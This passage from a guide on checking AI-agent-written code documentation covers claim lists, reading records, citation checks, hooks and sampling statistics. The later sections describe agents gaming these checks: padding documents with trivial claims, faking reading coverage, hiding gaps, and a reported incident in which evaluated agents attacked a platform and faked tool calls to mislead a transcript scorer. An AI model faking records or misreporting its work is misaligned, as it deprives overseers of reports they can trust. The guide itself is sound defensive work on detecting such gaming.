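The experts had scanned the first 10 to 20 lines, found the record layout correct and assumed the rest was too. The engineer objects that the parts people can easily verify are usually also easy for the model to get right. A correct record layout is therefore weak evidence about the business rules further down. Reading the whole text properly would have taken hours, even though this was one of the easier modules.

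Microsoft recommends giving the expert a list of the business rules the agent extracted and having the expert confirm or correct each one. This produces a marked list and a correction rate instead of a general impression. An expert can confirm rules without thinking, so a team could plant a few false ones and see whether the expert corrects them. The post is an opinion piece that reports neither error rates nor the accuracy of the module's documentation.

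### What the agent submits

To apply the checks, a team needs five things from each run:

1. The document.
2. The commit it describes.
3. A list of its claims, each with its kind (structure, behaviour, absence or reason) and its citations.
4. The reading record.
5. A list of what the agent did not read and what it could not verify.

For the job runner, part of a submission could look like this:

```text
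commit        jobrunner@4e1c9a2

claim 3       A job that hits a TransientError every time
              gets three attempts.
kind          behaviour
citations     worker.py:2-6  "for attempt in range(MAX_ATTEMPTS):"
              config.py:1    "MAX_ATTEMPTS = 3"

not read      the module that defines dead_letter
not verified  whether stored jobs survive a restart
              why the waits grow by five seconds
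```

The harness or an outside logger should supply the record of what the agent read. A program should work out which files the agent left unread, because agents' own accounts of their reading are often misleading. The agent can then explain why it considered a file irrelevant. It also has to list what it couldn't verify, since no log contains that.

Which checks apply depends on the kind of claim. An agent could avoid a test by labelling a claim about behaviour as one about structure, so whoever judges the citations should also confirm the labels.

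The team should write down in advance which questions the document must answer. For the job runner, these might include which errors trigger a retry, how long the runner waits between attempts, and what happens after the last failure. Without such a list, a page could pass every check on its claims and still leave out the dead-letter store.

### The order of the checks

1. **Check that the submission is complete.** A program can do this in seconds. If a part is missing, or the reading record reveals a gap that the agent didn't list, return the whole submission.
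2. **Run the mechanical checks on every claim.** A program confirms that each cited location, quotation and name exists and that the cited lines are in the reading record. This takes minutes at most. Return the claims that fail, and return the whole document if many do, because such failures are easy to avoid.
3. **Have a judge compare every claim with its cited lines.** This costs one short model call per claim. The agent rewrites contradicted claims. For undecided ones, it finds a better citation or moves the claim to the "not verified" list.
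4. **Test the claims about behaviour and check the described calls.** The first test may take hours to set up, and later ones much less. If a test fails, a person compares it with the sentence before anybody changes either.
5. **Edit the code and regenerate the text for a sample of claims.** Each edit takes at least six runs. If a claim doesn't follow the code, a person should check the similar claims on the page.
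6. **Give a person what is left.** This includes reasons, intended uses, claims that could do serious damage if wrong, and a random sample of the claims that have passed.
7. **Decide.** Accept the document, accept it with the unverified claims labelled, return it, or have a person write it. A limit of two returns keeps the agent from revising indefinitely.

Quick checks come first so that the team doesn't spend hours testing a page with invented citations. The exception is a large project, where an expert should review a single module before any tests, as Microsoft does. If there are 150 modules, the expert may find a systematic mistake before the agent repeats it in the other 149.

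Any claim the agent rewrites is a new claim, so it has to go through the mechanical checks again. Microsoft warns that an agent fixes only the mistake somebody points out, unless that person asks for the cause. If the agent has confused attempts with retries on one page, the team should check the other pages for the same mistake.

The costs in the next table are rough guides, since nobody has measured them side by side.

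| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a document written without the code | Claims that a model could guess | Unusual claims that are false | A few model runs |
| Reading record | Claims about code that never entered the context | Code that the agent received but misread | Seconds, once logging works |
| Mechanical citation checks | Invented files, lines, quotations and names | Real lines that don't support the claim | Seconds |
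| Judge with the cited lines | Claims that the lines contradict or leave open | Errors that judge and agent share | Minutes, plus a person's sample |
| Call graph and traces | Wrong calls and wrong order | Conditions that no traced input reaches | Hours to set up, then minutes |
| Tests based on claims | False claims about the tested cases | Omissions, reasons and untested cases | Minutes to hours per claim |
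| Regeneration after edits | Text that doesn't follow the code | A lapse in the one run under review | Six or more runs per edit |
| Rebuilding from the document | Missing detail | Errors that the project's tests don't cover | Model runs, plus existing tests |
| Follow-up questions | Functions that the agent can't follow | Wrong sentences about functions it can follow | An hour or so per module |
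| Expert review | Wrong reasons and misleading emphasis | Whatever a tired reader skims | The most per claim |

Microsoft has a similar table for documentation recovered from old systems, with seven levels of checks. The lowest level tests whether everything the document names exists in the code, and whether everything in the code appears in the document. The second test is worth copying because it finds modules the agent never mentioned. But Microsoft says this level proves there are "no hallucinations", which is too strong. The false sentence about three retries would pass because it contains no invented name.

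One of the highest levels compares the document with records of the system running in production. It produces one list of documented behaviour that doesn't appear in the records and another of recorded behaviour that isn't documented. Entries on the first list aren't necessarily false, since a year-end routine won't appear in a trace from June.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a document has 200 claims and 20 of them are false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

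| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| True claims | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

Of the 175 accepted claims, 4 are false. The share of false claims has fallen from 10% to 2.3%. In general, if p is the share of claims that are false, s the share of false claims that the checker catches, and f the share of true claims that it flags, then

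false share after checking = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In this example, 16 of the 25 flags are correct. If only 4 of the 200 claims were false, the same checker would flag, on average, about 3 of them and about 10 true claims, so about three in four flags would be wrong. Reviewers may then start dismissing flags, even though the correct ones matter as much as before.

Checking a random sample gives an idea of how many false claims remain. If a share q of the claims is false, the chance that a sample of n claims contains at least one false claim is

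P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When 5% of claims are false, a random sample of 20 claims has a 64% chance of including at least one false claim, and a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance. These figures assume a very long document. For a document with 200 claims, the chances are 66% and 97%.

A sample is less informative about claims that have already passed a good check, because few of them are false. A reviewer who samples 20 of the 175 accepted claims has only a 39% chance of finding at least one of the four false ones. With a sample of 60, the chance rises to 82%.

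The formula also requires a random sample. The COBOL experts read the opening lines, where errors were least likely, so their clean result was much less informative than a clean result from 20 claims drawn at random. If a random sample contains a false claim, the reviewer should check every claim of the same kind, because correcting only that one leaves the other false claims in place.

#### Checks that miss the same claims

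A second checker that also catches 80% of false claims might seem sure to catch most of the remaining four. If its misses are unrelated to the first checker's, it leaves 0.8 of a false claim on average. If it misses exactly the same claims, it leaves all four. It may also wrongly flag about nine more true claims, and somebody has to review those. The number that matters is how often the second checker misses a claim that the first has already missed:

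false claims left = false claims × P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the name `backoff` misleads two model judges in the retry example, it will probably mislead a third, but it can't affect the result of a test that records the waits.

A team can measure the overlap by planting 40 false claims in a document and running both checkers. Suppose each misses eight. If the misses are unrelated, the checkers should have only 1.6 misses in common on average (8 × 8 / 40). If they have seven in common, the second checker has caught only one of the eight claims that the first missed. The planted errors need to resemble those that agents make, or the result won't apply to real documents.

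### Where to enforce the rule

An agent can ignore its instructions, even though they are the easiest place to put the rule. Claude Code loads project instructions from `CLAUDE.md` at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration". In Shin's experiments, some models ignored even an explicit order to read files one by one. The instructions are still the right place to explain the submission format.

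A tool can also refuse to write until the agent has read something. Claude Code has a rule that sounds like this. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the agent must read an existing file before editing it. For documentation the rule does little:

- It covers only the file that the agent is changing, not the code that the text describes.
- It doesn't apply to new files, and a new document is a new file.
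- Models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 can edit a file they haven't read if reading it wouldn't need a permission prompt.
- Searching a single file with `grep` counts as reading it, even though the search may print only one line.

A team can build a stricter rule with *hooks*, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points in a session. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* includes a script that runs before each write and blocks the write if the file is on a protected list. A team could adapt the script to block writes to a documentation folder until the required lines of code have appeared in tool results. The agent receives the script's message, so it learns which files it still has to read.

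Such a hook can easily fail to block anything. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that the script has to end with exit code 2 to block a write. Exit code 1, the usual Unix failure code, normally lets the write go ahead. So does a script that crashes or times out, unless the team sets the `onFailure` option to `block`. The session log that a hook receives may also lag behind the conversation, so the script could miss the agent's latest reads. A second hook that records each tool call as it finishes would avoid this. Because the example script watches only the editing tools, the agent can still change the file with a shell command.

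Hooks can also run when the agent tries to finish, which is a good time to check the whole claim list. However, if the script prints nothing to standard output and its error message reports a missing file, Claude Code treats the hook as broken and lets the agent stop. A citation checker that reports a nonexistent path could trigger this exception by accident.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex can run hooks before a tool call and when the agent stops. A user must review and trust these hooks before they run, unless an administrator manages them. OpenHands' *Hooks* lists "enforce quality checks before stopping" among their uses. OpenHands' hook format is compatible with Claude Code's, so the same script can work in both. With either Codex or OpenHands, the team has to write its own check.

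The final decision should come from an automated check that runs before anyone merges the document into the repository. The check applies to every agent and human author, it examines the final text, and an agent can't avoid it by choosing another tool. Gaigalas's quotation check already works this way.

Only checks with a stable yes-or-no result should block a merge. If a model judge wrongly flags 5% of true claims and its errors are independent, a document of 180 claims, all true, would pass without a flag about once in 10,000 attempts (0.95¹⁸⁰). The judge's flags should go to a reviewer instead. Hooks are still useful for alerting the agent to problems while it can easily fix them.

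### When the evidence becomes the target

A reading record is good evidence when the agent reads files in order to write about them. But once the team demands full coverage, the agent can print every file and then write what it would have written anyway. Just opening the files is even easier, and may leave most of their lines unread.

Counting the lines that tools return makes coverage harder to fake. According to Anthropic, when a successful command in Claude Code prints more than about 30,000 characters, the model by default receives only a short preview and the location of a file with the rest. An agent that prints a whole repository with one command therefore receives little of it. But an agent could print the files in small portions and ignore them all, so coverage can't replace tests of the documentation's claims.

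Requiring a citation for every claim encourages safe, trivial claims, such as "`worker.py` defines `run`". If an agent adds 200 of these to a document that has 200 claims, 20 of them false, the share of false claims drops from 10% to 5%. The chance that a random sample of 20 contains a false claim drops from 88% to 64%, although the document still has all its errors. Sampling each kind of claim separately helps, as does the list of questions that the document must answer.

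An agent might also tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a July 2026 incident. During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways to alter them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls. That setting was far from documentation, but the tampering is a good reason to keep the log where the agent can't write to it.

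The list of unread and unverified material is especially easy to make unreliable. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that graders in training may prefer a report presented as complete to one with an acknowledged gap, which would teach models to hide gaps. OpenAI tried to counter false claims in its o3 model by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading.

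If the team rejects every document in which the agent admits a gap, people will adjust their prompts until the agent admits fewer. The team should instead assign someone to work on the admitted gaps, and return the document if it finds gaps the agent didn't disclose. Changing the follow-up questions, edits and traced inputs from one document to the next also helps, because nobody can then prepare for them.

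### Matching the effort to the risk

How much checking makes sense depends on what happens if the document is wrong. The levels below are suggestions and don't come from a published standard.

| Document | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| Internal notes | Mechanical checks and a label that nobody has reviewed the text |
| Architecture page for new developers | The same checks, a judge for every claim, and a person's check of 20 random claims |
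| Instructions for handling failed payments | All of these, a test for every claim about behaviour, edits for the most damaging claims, and a random sample of 60 |
| Safety-critical manual | A qualified person confirms every claim, with the other checks as support |

Sampling isn't enough for a safety-critical manual. If 8 of its 200 claims were false, a random sample of 60 would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

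Checking can also take longer than writing the documentation by hand. A developer who knows the job runner could describe its retries correctly in ten minutes, less time than it takes to set up the tests and regenerate the page six times. Even with larger code, anyone who checks every claim against the source has done much of the work of documenting it.

Checking an agent's documentation can take less time than writing it by hand if a team reuses its checks across many modules. Suppose the checks take 40 hours to set up, and an expert then needs two minutes to confirm each of 60 business rules in a module. One module takes 42 hours, while writing the page by hand might take eight. For 150 modules, the total is 340 hours, compared with 1,200 by hand. But if each rule takes ten minutes because the expert has to trace it through the code, the total rises to 1,540 hours and writing by hand is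 faster.

These numbers are invented, and the comparison is fair only if both kinds of page have to meet the same standard. People make mistakes in documentation too, and automated tests keep working after the next change to the code, whoever wrote the page. Still, the time an expert needs per claim has a large effect on the result, and a team can easily measure it by timing an expert on one module before it has the agent document the other 149.
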